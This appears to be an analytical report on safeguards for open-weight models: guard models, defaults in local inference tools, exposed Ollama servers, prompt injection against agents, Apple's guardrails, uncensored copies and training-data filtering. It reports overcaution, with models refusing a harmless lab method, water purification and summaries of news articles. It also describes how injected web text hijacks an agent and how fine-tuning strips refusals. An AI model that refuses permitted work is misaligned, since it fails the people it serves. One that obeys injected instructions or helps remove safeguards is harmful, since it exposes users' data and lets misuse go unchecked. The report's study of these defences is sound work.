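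False alarms can also drive people to unguarded models. Researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples so that microbes are easier to study. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Anthropic's hosted model Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, rated their answers highly for factual accuracy. Constantinides concluded that biologists need a backup model for tasks that Claude refuses.

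This example covers only one question, and the guardrail belonged to a hosted service rather than an open-weight model. But an operator whose own guard behaved this way could remove it in a minute. If many honest operators did so, their customers would lose its protection, though it would never have stopped a criminal.

Making a guard stricter can also make it flag more harmless requests. In Waibl and colleagues' tests of disguised requests, a commercial detector called Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful ones, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests disguised in similar ways. Few operators could leave it on with that many false alarms.

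### The case for publishing guards

The argument for publishing guards doesn't depend on stopping people who want to remove them. Tse and colleagues list much the same benefits as the UK AI Security Institute: fewer accidents, less misuse by unsophisticated users, and a starting point for people who build products. They cite the institute for these benefits, so the two lists aren't independent evidence. Neither gives figures for how many accidents guards have prevented.

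Guard models are still useful against accidents, because language models can produce harmful answers when nobody wants them to. A customer in distress may ask a shopping assistant about self-harm, and the assistant may give a harmful answer despite being trained to refuse. A guard model gives the operator a second chance to catch that answer before the customer sees it. The operator has no reason to switch the guard off, because they want to prevent such answers.

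Operators can also damage a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its old customer emails might not notice that the chatbot now answers requests it used to decline. Fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change a guard model, which has its own weights, so the guard model could catch some of the new failures if the company runs it.

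Guards can also protect customers from each other. On a service where people share what the model writes, one customer may try to produce threats against another. That customer can't edit the operator's code to remove the guard, so the guard can block the threats.

A published guard also saves small operators a lot of work. Few of them could collect and label nearly 14,000 examples, as Meta did, but running a finished guard is cheap. Waibl and colleagues paid about 7 cents to run Llama Guard 4 on 1,400 requests, at an average of 0.3 seconds per request, and 11 cents to run gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which averaged 0.5 seconds. At those prices, screening a million requests would cost between $50 and $80. Checking answers too would cost more.

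### Why Casper and colleagues leave filters out

Casper and colleagues think filters are well worth publishing, but leave them out of their list of research problems because users can trivially disable them. They also point out that companies use filters around closed models, so research on making filters more accurate isn't specific to open-weight models.

This exclusion is a decision about the scope of a research paper. The same list also excludes ordinary safety training, incident reporting, documentation, and know-your-customer checks, and Casper and colleagues state that leaving these out doesn't mean they are unimportant.

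Casper and colleagues are looking for protection that remains after someone has removed every removable safeguard. In the formula, $h$ is then 1 and the guard blocks nothing, however accurate it is. The UK AI Security Institute's argument about accidents concerns operators who want the guard to work, for whom $h$ is close to 0. The institute doesn't treat guards as a substitute for stronger measures, and it counts careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model among the most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights.

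In their framework, Tse and colleagues recommend guard models as one of several safeguards. But when they assess the risk that remains after a release, they count only safety training as still in force, and they warn that fine-tuning can undo that too. A developer who followed this advice would publish a guard with the weights, but would decide whether to release the model as if nobody were going to run the guard.

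## Local inference tools and locally run agents

Whether a guard model runs on a home computer depends largely on the inference tool, the program that runs the chat model. People who run a language model at home usually install an existing tool, such as Ollama, llama.cpp or LM Studio, and many keep its default settings. The makers of these tools therefore have much the same influence over safeguards as the makers of Stable Diffusion's interfaces had over its image filter.

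### What the tools do by default

llama.cpp is an engine for running models on ordinary computers. It reads a file of weights and computes the model's answer. As *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) explains, its file format, GGUF, lets a computer with too little graphics memory use its main memory as well, which is slower but makes room for larger models. More than half of the uncensored copies in that study came in this format.

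Ollama and LM Studio make it easier to download and run models. After answering a prompt, Ollama keeps the model loaded for five minutes in case another follows. The company behind Ollama doesn't see prompts that people run locally, so it can't check them for abuse.

All three can also run as servers, so that other programs, such as a note-taking app, can send prompts to the model. Some models can also generate requests, known as tool calls, for actions like searching the web or reading a file.

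| Default | Ollama | llama.cpp | LM Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can connect to the server | Programs on the same computer | Programs on the same computer | Programs on the same computer |
| Login | None | A key, if the operator sets one | A token, if the operator requires one |
| Before a tool call | Left to the connected program | The web interface asks the user | The chat window asks the user |
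| Filter on prompts or answers | None among its settings | Left to the operator | None among its server settings |

The login row matters once other machines can reach the server. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a rule that warns companies about exposed servers, cites Ollama's lack of a login as the reason for concern. llama.cpp's key is optional, according to a guide on Mintlify, and LM Studio's *Server Settings* lists authentication as a switch. However, LM Studio requires the operator to turn authentication on before other programs can use the tools the operator has set up, which may reach private files.

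These defaults control who can use the model and what it can do on the computer, but not what it writes. Unless the operator adds a filter, the only check on content is the model's tendency to refuse.

The model's developer did not choose these settings. LM Studio prompts the user before each tool call when running gpt-oss, but another program running the same weights may not. OpenAI can recommend this safeguard, but only a program's maker can turn it on for everyone who installs the program.

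llama.cpp's *Security Policy* leaves most of the work to the operator. It advises people to isolate the model from the rest of the computer, screen what goes into it, and test how it responds to prompt injection. The project doesn't count problems in these areas as vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. That is a reasonable position for a project that volunteers maintain, but a beginner who never reads the policy gets nothing from it.

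A tool maker could ship a guard model and switch it on by default. This would reach people who never open the settings and have never heard of Llama Guard. But many laptops lack the memory for a second model, and the default would mostly help with accidents.

### Servers that strangers can use

Operators often have good reasons to open a server to other machines. LM Studio's *Serve on Local Network* suggests running a model on a powerful computer and using it from weaker ones, or letting several people share it. In Ollama, the operator opens the server by changing one setting, the address on which it accepts connections. If no firewall or router blocks outside traffic, anyone on the internet who finds the server can then use the model.

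*Silent Brothers* describes a search for such servers by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they made 7.23 million observations of Ollama servers and counted 175,108 separate hosts (machines reachable over the internet) in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of the hosts were in China.

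The total includes every host seen over the 293 days, and far fewer were online at any one time. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. Home internet addresses also change, so the true total is lower if the scan counted some machines again under new addresses.

Most of the servers ran small models. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Amazon's Ergo. Nearly three quarters of the compression settings the scan recorded were 4-bit, which shrinks a model enough to fit on consumer hardware.

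Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that operators have connected the servers to other software, and rates the combination of tools and open access as the most severe risk it found. But the label describes what a model supports, and a server can advertise tool calling with no tools connected, so the share with access to files or other programs could be much lower than 48%.

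The scan also found at least 201 hosts with standard system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules. This is 0.1% of the total, but the scan could read only prompts that the servers revealed, and it searched for known templates. The count therefore leaves out operators who wrote such a prompt from scratch or downloaded an uncensored copy of a model.

The scan could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, and it could not identify the people running the hosts. From outside, a server that a university deliberately opened to its students looks much the same as one that a hobbyist exposed by changing a setting and forgetting about it. The scan also counted servers rather than prompts, so it can't show how often strangers used them or for what.

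A later, higher estimate by the security company Cyera put the number of exposed Ollama servers at roughly 300,000 in May 2026, according to NewMaxx (2026), a pseudonymous blogger. The two estimates may use different methods, so the difference doesn't establish that the number grew. Cyera had also found a flaw that let outsiders read a server's memory, including other users' conversations. Ollama had fixed the flaw in February but didn't identify the fix as a security update in the release notes, so many operators may not have known they needed it.

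An operator with an exposed server has good reason to want protection. Strangers use the machine for free while the operator pays for the electricity. If the model can search the operator's documents, a stranger may be able to get them just by asking. If the model can act online, its traffic appears to come from the operator's home.

The strangers don't control the code, so a wrapper guardrail can restrain them if the operator puts it between the internet and the Ollama server. A guard model in the operator's chat app doesn't restrict someone who connects to the server directly. A login in front of the server would usually do more than a guardrail, because it keeps strangers out whatever they ask. Going back to the original address setting is even simpler.

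Closing these servers might not prevent much misuse. A spammer who lost access could run most of the same small models on his own computer. He would lose the free computing power and the cover of someone else's address, which matter most if he needs to produce text in bulk. Some of the unguarded harmful requests therefore come through operators who would gladly install a guard, but nobody knows how many.

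### Agents that read other people's text

An agent is a program that lets a model take actions, often many in a row, towards a goal. OpenClaw, for example, runs on the user's machine and can use a model served by LM Studio. If a user asks an agent to compare hotels or answer routine emails, it has to read text written by strangers, some of whom may be trying to influence the agent.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives instructions and outside content as one sequence of text. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of three hotels. The agent's code fetches the hotels' web pages and adds their text to the system prompt and the user's request. Markers can show where each part came from, but the model still has to determine which parts are instructions. If one page contains a sentence telling assistants to send the user's travel documents to the site, the model may treat that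 sentence as part of its task. It then outputs a request to send the documents, which the agent's code can't distinguish from a request the user wanted.

The person who wrote the page never touches the user's computer. As SentinelLABS points out, a model that can read images can also pick up instructions from them.

Training gives some protection, since the gpt-oss models learned to give text from tools the lowest priority. But gpt-oss-20b often failed to follow its system message in the "access granted" test. That test didn't use web pages, but it shows that a model may not always follow the order of priority it learned, so training shouldn't be the only safeguard on an agent with access to someone's files.

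The user can also add safeguards outside the model, and has no reason to remove them, since doing so could let a hotel's website take over the agent.

Input screening checks outside text before the model reads it. llama.cpp recommends, among other precautions, models that detect injection attempts. The difficulty is that an attacker can keep trying. If a screen misses a share $m$ of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ gets past it is:

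$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

If a screen missed 5% of malicious emails and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 40% with ten emails and 92% with fifty. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same email ten times may get the same result each time, while an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. The model also has to follow the instruction once it gets past the screen. Still, repetition is a good reason to measure attacks over several tries, as the developers' figures in the *International AI Safety Report* do, and not to rely on a screen alone to protect an inbox that anyone can write to.

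Permission prompts leave the decision to the user. When a model in LM Studio makes a tool call, a window shows the call before it runs, and the user can approve, edit or refuse it. This could stop the hotel page's request even if the screen and the model both missed the problem, because the user would see the agent trying to send travel documents to a hotel they hadn't booked.

A security notice from July 2026 shows the value of this default. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, reported that an outsider could place an opening message in a user's conversation in llama.cpp's web interface. If the user had enabled tools, the attacker could use that message to steal data or run commands on the computer. By default, the interface asked the user to confirm each tool call. Corona listed this confirmation as an effective protection, along with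 leaving tools off and running the program in a sandbox. A login key did not help, because the user's browser already had it.

This evidence covers which protections apply to one flaw, but not how often people read the question before they click. LM Studio lets users always allow a particular tool, and someone who has approved the same harmless action thirty times has an obvious reason to do so. The tool then runs without confirmation, even when an injected instruction triggers it. Asking only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, buying or deleting, would give users fewer questions and perhaps more reason to read them.

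A sandbox is a closed-off environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can use only the files and connections the user gives it. It limits the damage when other safeguards fail. The model may still follow the hotel page's instruction, but it can't send travel documents that aren't in the sandbox. A sandbox protects less when the agent needs more access to do its job. An agent that answers email has to read and send messages, so it could still forward a private message to the wrong person. To guard against this, the user needs a narrower rule, such as letting the agent write drafts but requiring a person to send them.

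An agent with broad access can also undermine its own guardrails. If it can edit the file that holds its permission settings, an attacker could inject an instruction to turn off requests for approval. The guardrail would then fail for the same reason it does on a criminal's own machine, because the person it was supposed to restrain would control the code. The settings therefore need to be somewhere the agent can't write to.

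Flaws in the inference tool are another way around these checks. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* describes ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. Five still had no official patch on 1 June 2026, though Cyera published its own patches for them. A willing user who has set up screening, confirmations and a sandbox still has to keep the software up to date, which a hosted service does for its customers.

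### Guardrails that the operating system enforces

Running a model locally doesn't always put its user in control. Apple builds a language model of about 3 billion parameters into its operating systems for phones, tablets, computers and headsets. The model runs on the user's device, and app makers can use it through Apple's Foundation Models framework, which applies guardrails. Apple doesn't publish it as an open-weight model.

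Apple explains in *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, that it trained these guardrails itself and applies them to both the model's input and its output. The input includes the app's instructions and tool calls as well as the user's prompt. The output check is meant to catch harmful answers even when someone writes a prompt that gets past the input check. When either check blocks something, the app receives an error, and the developer has to decide what to show the user.

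App makers can turn off Apple's guardrails for tasks like summarising news articles, according to an Apple employee in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. This relaxed setting applies only when the model returns plain text, as a developer notes in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. If the app asks for structured data, such as a player's name and date of birth in separate fields, the default guardrails stay on.

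The relaxed setting also leaves the model's trained-in refusals in place. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the maker of a news app reported that the errors had stopped but the model now often declined to summarise articles, especially about politics. These refusals were harder to handle than the errors because they came as plain text, like any other answer. An Apple engineer confirmed that an app can't always tell a refusal from an answer.

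The setting is in the app's code, so a person using a diary app on a phone can't change it. A programmer could choose the relaxed setting in their own app, but would still face the model's refusals and whatever limits Apple keeps. Apple also sets legal limits. macOS 27 includes a command, `fm serve`, that makes the model available to other programs on the same Mac, much as Ollama does. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer who wanted to build on the command quotes a notice that forbids programs from using Apple's models except as Apple expressly permits.

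Apple can also correct a fault in the model on devices that people already own, because new versions arrive with ordinary system updates. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions so far. OpenAI likewise corrected a fault in GPT-4o on its servers, but couldn't do this with gpt-oss.

The drawback for app makers is less stability. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests that used to work began to trigger the guardrails around the time of the 26.5 update. Apple lists no new model for 26.5, so it may have changed the guardrails separately, but one developer's report isn't enough to confirm this. Apple's staff asked for examples but didn't offer a way to restore the earlier behaviour.

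False alarms were a frequent complaint during testing. One developer working on a camping assistant reported that the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts, including questions about purifying water. Another found that a 2025 test version wouldn't name the capital of France but would answer the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. Apple fixed this in the next test version. On a test version of iOS 27, the guardrails blocked a question about the snooker player Judd Trump, possibly because of his surname. Pictures of Donald Trump also caused problems for Stable Diffusion's filter. These reports come from forums where people post when something goes wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

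People who can't remove a model's guardrails can switch to another model. When one developer tested an app on a personal journal, Apple's guardrails blocked an entry about a violent crime against a friend. The developer considered catching the error and passing the entry to a downloaded model instead. Mac owners can also switch models by installing Ollama, because Apple's guardrails cover only Apple's model.

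## Uncensored copies of open-weight language models

A Mac owner who installs a different model to avoid Apple's guardrails will probably find that it refuses some requests too. These refusals come from the model's training, and no setting in the inference tool can switch them off, so they seem to be a stronger safeguard than a filter in the software around the model.

But anyone who has the weights can also change them, or download a copy that someone else has changed. People who share such copies often call them "uncensored". Moving a safeguard into the weights therefore helps only if removing it takes more effort than deleting a filter, and only against people who have to remove it themselves.

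### What it costs to remove refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning them on ten examples written for the purpose. This cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, according to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Another team undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes a third team that needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 answer nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously refused.

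Gomes argues that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place, because fine-tuning also removed the guardrails from GPT-3.5. But a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can inspect the examples they send, turn down a job or close an account, while nobody can take back weights that are already public.

Developers and researchers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by tampering with 21 open-weight models in nine ways. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They excluded any version that lost more than a tenth of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This ruled out models that complied with harmful requests but had lost much of their general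 ability, such as the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B, whose test score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the rule, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A quicker test of two larger models showed no sign that larger models resist tampering better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, while the 8-billion version scored 0.83 under the same attack.

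Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had altered to resist tampering. Most did about as badly as the original. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only 0.18 on the general test before anyone tampered with it, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, to three models each, and none withstood all the attacks while leaving the model as capable as before. They cite a review which found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, but the most that outside testers have found is several hundred.

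The University of Waterloo's press release for this research, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, slightly overstates how widely the findings apply. All 21 models in the main test had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some were base models with no chat training. The results are good evidence about models that people run at home, but less direct evidence about the strongest models. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that removing the refusals from GLM-5.3, one of those stronger models, cost about $1,200.

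*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a finished model. The security company Alice stripped the refusals from six families of models and compared the answers of the original and stripped versions. It reports that an original model will refuse to explain how to make an illegal drug, but stripped copies will explain it. Alice sells safety testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in the subject, but its result is what the academic work would predict.

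By May 2026, removing a model's refusals had also become much easier. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports that new software can do it in as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that the task used to require a senior data scientist and that a $400 laptop was now enough.

A filter can be removed in a few seconds. Trained-in refusals take more effort to remove, but still only a few minutes in some cases and the equivalent of a few days' wages in others. Some developers now assume that someone will remove the refusals from their model, so they test a modified version themselves before release.

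### Weakening refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments also showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and Tse and colleagues warn operators that this can happen by accident. Hossain and colleagues measured the effect on newer models. On their scale of harmful answers, the chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after deliberate tampering.

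The defences look better in this setting. One reduced the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the 0.85. In another test, the researchers adjusted a defence to suit Qwen3-8B and tried a much weaker attack. The model scored 0.07 with the defence and 0.56 without it. But no defence they adjusted this way kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

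A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its appointment letters is much closer to the weak case than to the strong one. A defence that is nearly useless against an attacker may therefore be worth having for the clinic, if it doesn't make the model noticeably worse at its task. Several of the defences did make models noticeably worse, and two of them cut Llama's score on the general test from around 0.4 to below 0.1.

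Fine-tuning can also do damage in areas unrelated to the new training data. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on other topics after researchers trained them to write insecure computer code. A software firm that trained an assistant on its own careless code might not see anything as dramatic, but it would have little reason to check how the assistant responds to a suicidal user.

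An operator who fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the developer's published results describe only the original.

### Counting the copies

People who deliberately remove a model's refusals often publish the modified copy, mostly on Hugging Face. Several groups have counted these copies, and their totals differ widely because they searched for different things.

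*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched for about twenty words and word fragments in the names, tags and descriptions of Hugging Face repositories (project pages that usually hold one model each). In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the results. NPR counted models labeled "abliterated", a term for one way of removing refusals. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) added two more labels.

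| Date | Source | Search | Repositories found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 September 2025 | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| January 2024 to early March 2026 | 10a Labs | 55 terms, with false matches removed | 12,360 |
| May 2026 | WYSU | "Abliterated" | Over 6,000 (about 600 in 2024) |
| July 2026 | Stokel-Walker | "Abliterated", "uncensored" or the name of a removal tool | Over 6,500 |

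The last two searches were much narrower, so the number of copies almost certainly didn't halve in the spring of 2026, even though the last column might suggest it did. NPR's figures are a fairer comparison because both refer to the same label. They show a tenfold rise since 2024, though some of that could come from the label catching on.

Searching for words also produces false matches. 10a Labs started with 17,727 candidates and discarded 5,367, or 30%. The 2025 study filtered its results by type of model but didn't check whether anyone had removed each model's refusals. One of its search terms was "roleplay", which people also use to describe models for interactive fiction, so its total probably includes some models whose refusals nobody had removed. Both studies would also have missed an uncensored copy whose name and description contained none of their search terms.

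Most of the 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs count are repeats. Only 3,471 are original uncensored models, made by removing a model's refusals. Another 8,164 are existing copies compressed to run on ordinary computers, and three accounts produced over half of these. The rest are blends of several models, along with a few training datasets.

Based on the 10a Labs total, uncensored copies still make up less than half of one percent of the public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that the site had 2,669,509 of these repositories on 28 February 2026.

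Production has risen sharply, however. Until November 2025, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. Then a developer released software that automated the process, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts that had published at least one such model grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

### From downloads to harm

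Download figures seem more relevant than a count of files. The repositories in the 2025 study had 43.1 million downloads in total, while one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people are behind its download counts. Someone who downloads the same model to a newly rented cloud machine every morning adds hundreds of downloads a year, while someone who downloads it once and passes the copy around a forum adds only one. The study had no figures for 837 of the repositories, and its data didn't cover downloads from other sites.

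A download also doesn't show what the person asked the model. The study tested 20 modified models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe prompts, nearly all of them plain requests with no trickery. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. This confirms that the modified copies mostly work as labeled, and that ordinary models' guardrails are far from reliable. But partial answers counted as compliance, and the test didn't measure whether a criminal could have done anything useful with the answers or how often real users make such requests.

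10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. It considered the rest ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. The malicious class is broad, since it includes programs for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails" as well as programs for hacking and fraud. Many of the projects may have hardly any users. They averaged about seven stars each, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

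Direct evidence of harm is thin. NPR's examples include accounts on X that claimed to have made pornography with modified models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a tool for removing guardrails to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These are all online posts, and none shows that a crime took place or that it would have failed with an ordinary model.

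The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because people run these models on their own computers, where nobody monitors their use. A scam victim can't tell which model wrote the message. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, worries less about the information some modified models provide than about their tone. He has seen them respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and he fears the effect on someone who has no one else to talk to.

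People also have respectable reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. Hunter suggests that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, and Schwartz mentions security research and catching criminals. About 16% of the projects on GitHub process documents. A program that summarises court files or reports of abuse could get the same kind of refusals as the news app built on Apple's model.

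In July 2026, after an attacker used AI agents to break into Hugging Face's systems, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack data, and it didn't work (Boudier, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, 2026). The models' guardrails blocked the requests, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, according to *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is a good argument for having an open-weight model available, but a weaker one for uncensored copies, because the ordinary version of GLM-5.2 did the job.

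Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal tools, told NPR that a handful of companies decide what AI models may discuss, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power permanently. His case doesn't depend on any particular use of the models, so evidence about harm alone won't settle it.

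### Deterrence, and the person who publishes a copy

Trained-in refusals might still matter a lot if, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts, many users never remove them. Someone who asks a model for help with something vicious late at night and gives up after a refusal has been deterred, even though an expert could have removed the refusal in ten minutes.

But only one person needs the skill to remove a model's guardrails, and everyone else can download the result. If removing them from a large model costs $1,200 and 10,000 people download it, that is 12 cents per download. With a filter, each operator at least has to switch it off on their own machine.

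For refusals to hold across the whole population, everyone who can remove them has to decide against publishing. Suppose 10,000 people are able to strip a particular model, and each has a one in a thousand chance of sharing the result. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody shares it is:

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

That is about 1 in 22,000. The numbers are invented, and people's decisions aren't independent, but more than a thousand accounts already publish uncensored copies, so the general point still holds. It also applies to the biggest models. Stokel-Walker found uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, and one advertised for Kimi K3.1.

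So the deterrent is whatever trouble people have finding and running a copy someone else has made, not the difficulty of removing refusals.

People who want to use an uncensored copy first have to know that such copies exist, and many chatbot users don't. They also need a suitable computer. About 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs count hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good laptop but are far weaker than the best models. Anyone who wants an uncensored copy of one of the largest models has to rent a machine, which costs money and usually means giving a company payment details.

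Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warns in *Hugging Face* that models can contain viruses, although the company Hugging Face arranges scans and shows the results before a download. The quality of a model stripped of its guardrails is also uncertain, because often only the uploader has tested it.

The growth of the projects on GitHub suggests that this kind of friction matters. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the automated tool led to a surge in new copies. 10a Labs points out that the acceleration coincided with improvements to Ollama's library of ready-to-run models, which includes some uncensored ones. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A convenient way to install a few uncensored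 models seems to have increased their use more than thousands of extra copies did, though timing alone can't prove the cause.

Of the projects, 110 mention the messaging app Telegram, where a bot can pass users' questions to an uncensored model on someone else's computer. This is even more convenient, because users don't need to download a model, own hardware that can run it or have any technical knowledge. But whoever runs the bot can read everything they ask, which would put off offenders who avoid cloud services for fear of leaving a trail.

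Trained-in refusals therefore still stop people who act on impulse, don't know about the alternatives, or use a system that somebody else runs. They also protect users who never wanted a harmful answer. They do very little against anyone willing to spend an afternoon looking for an uncensored copy, as someone planning a fraud or an attack over several weeks could. How much misuse falls into each group is as uncertain as the share of harmful requests that never reaches a guard model.

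### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's rules matter because it is the main platform and so much depends on how easily people can find a copy. Its policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove such material or disable access to it. Users can also report models, and Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag for violent and sexual content.

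Stokel-Walker points out that the maker of a model without refusals didn't necessarily design it for breaking into computers. The policy therefore leaves room for most uncensored copies, and Hugging Face has to judge whether a model is general-purpose or a hacking tool.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as being for "offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader still had other uncensored models on the site. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which the uploader said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models, with descriptions much like that of the removed model, were also still available. The uploader of one claimed to have tested it on producing working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed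 one model and not the rest.

If Hugging Face based its decision on the model's name, the rule is easy to evade. An uploader could publish identical weights under a blander name, and they would be just as useful to a criminal. Judging models by what they can do would be more consistent, but it would also restrict security researchers and require Hugging Face to test thousands of models.

A takedown also removes only one copy. On average, other people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times, often under different accounts and sometimes on different sites. Others had made about 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 models, so removing that producer's page would barely affect the supply.

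However, a few accounts supply most of the downloads. In the 2025 study, the five most popular accounts were responsible for 60.6% of downloads, and the top 20 for 85.8%. If Hugging Face acted against those 20 accounts, casual users would notice, at least for a while. This may already have happened on a smaller scale. An account with 936 compressed copies, 11% of all those 10a Labs found, disappeared from the site after the count, but 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face removed it or the owner left.

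The history of image models suggests that platform bans on uncensored language models might have only a short-lived effect. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the sharing site Civitai banned models made to produce likenesses of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes when journalists drew attention to them. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* later found many others still there, and most of the users it had previously identified still had accounts. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool for removing guardrails available if the platforms turn against uncensored models.

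Experts who spoke to Stokel-Walker disagreed about what the platform should do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove a model's guardrails themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. He also thinks such models help security professionals investigate flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the current removal methods possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" and would like a way to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

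Woodward's gap is the strongest reason for takedowns, because removing uncensored copies can keep them from people who wouldn't make their own. Gomes warns that when authorities restrict access to open models without offering an alternative, some of the activity moves to places with less oversight. Uncensored copies could move too, and researchers can count them, test them and see who publishes them only because most are on a searchable public website.

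## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can leave text on a dangerous subject out of a model's training data. Even a copy with its refusals removed can then give little technical help on that subject, because the model never learned much about it. Users can't switch this safeguard off, so it still works when a criminal runs the model on their own computer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training language models from scratch with and without text containing dangerous knowledge. The researchers came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

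### How the filter chose documents

The team filtered out "biothreat proxy knowledge" instead of working with real weapons instructions. This knowledge covers subjects close to biological weapons, such as how viruses spread and how scientists modify them, but is fairly harmless in itself. Experts had already collected scientific papers on these subjects for a test called WMDP-Bio. The team used a language model to list the technical terms in 15,231 of the papers, then kept 6,178 terms that were much less common in ordinary biology.

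Each training document then went through up to two steps:

1. A program searched the document for the listed terms. If it found fewer than two, the document stayed in. About 92% of documents passed at this point.
2. A small classifier read the rest and scored how likely each one was to be about the target subjects. Documents that scored above a threshold were out.

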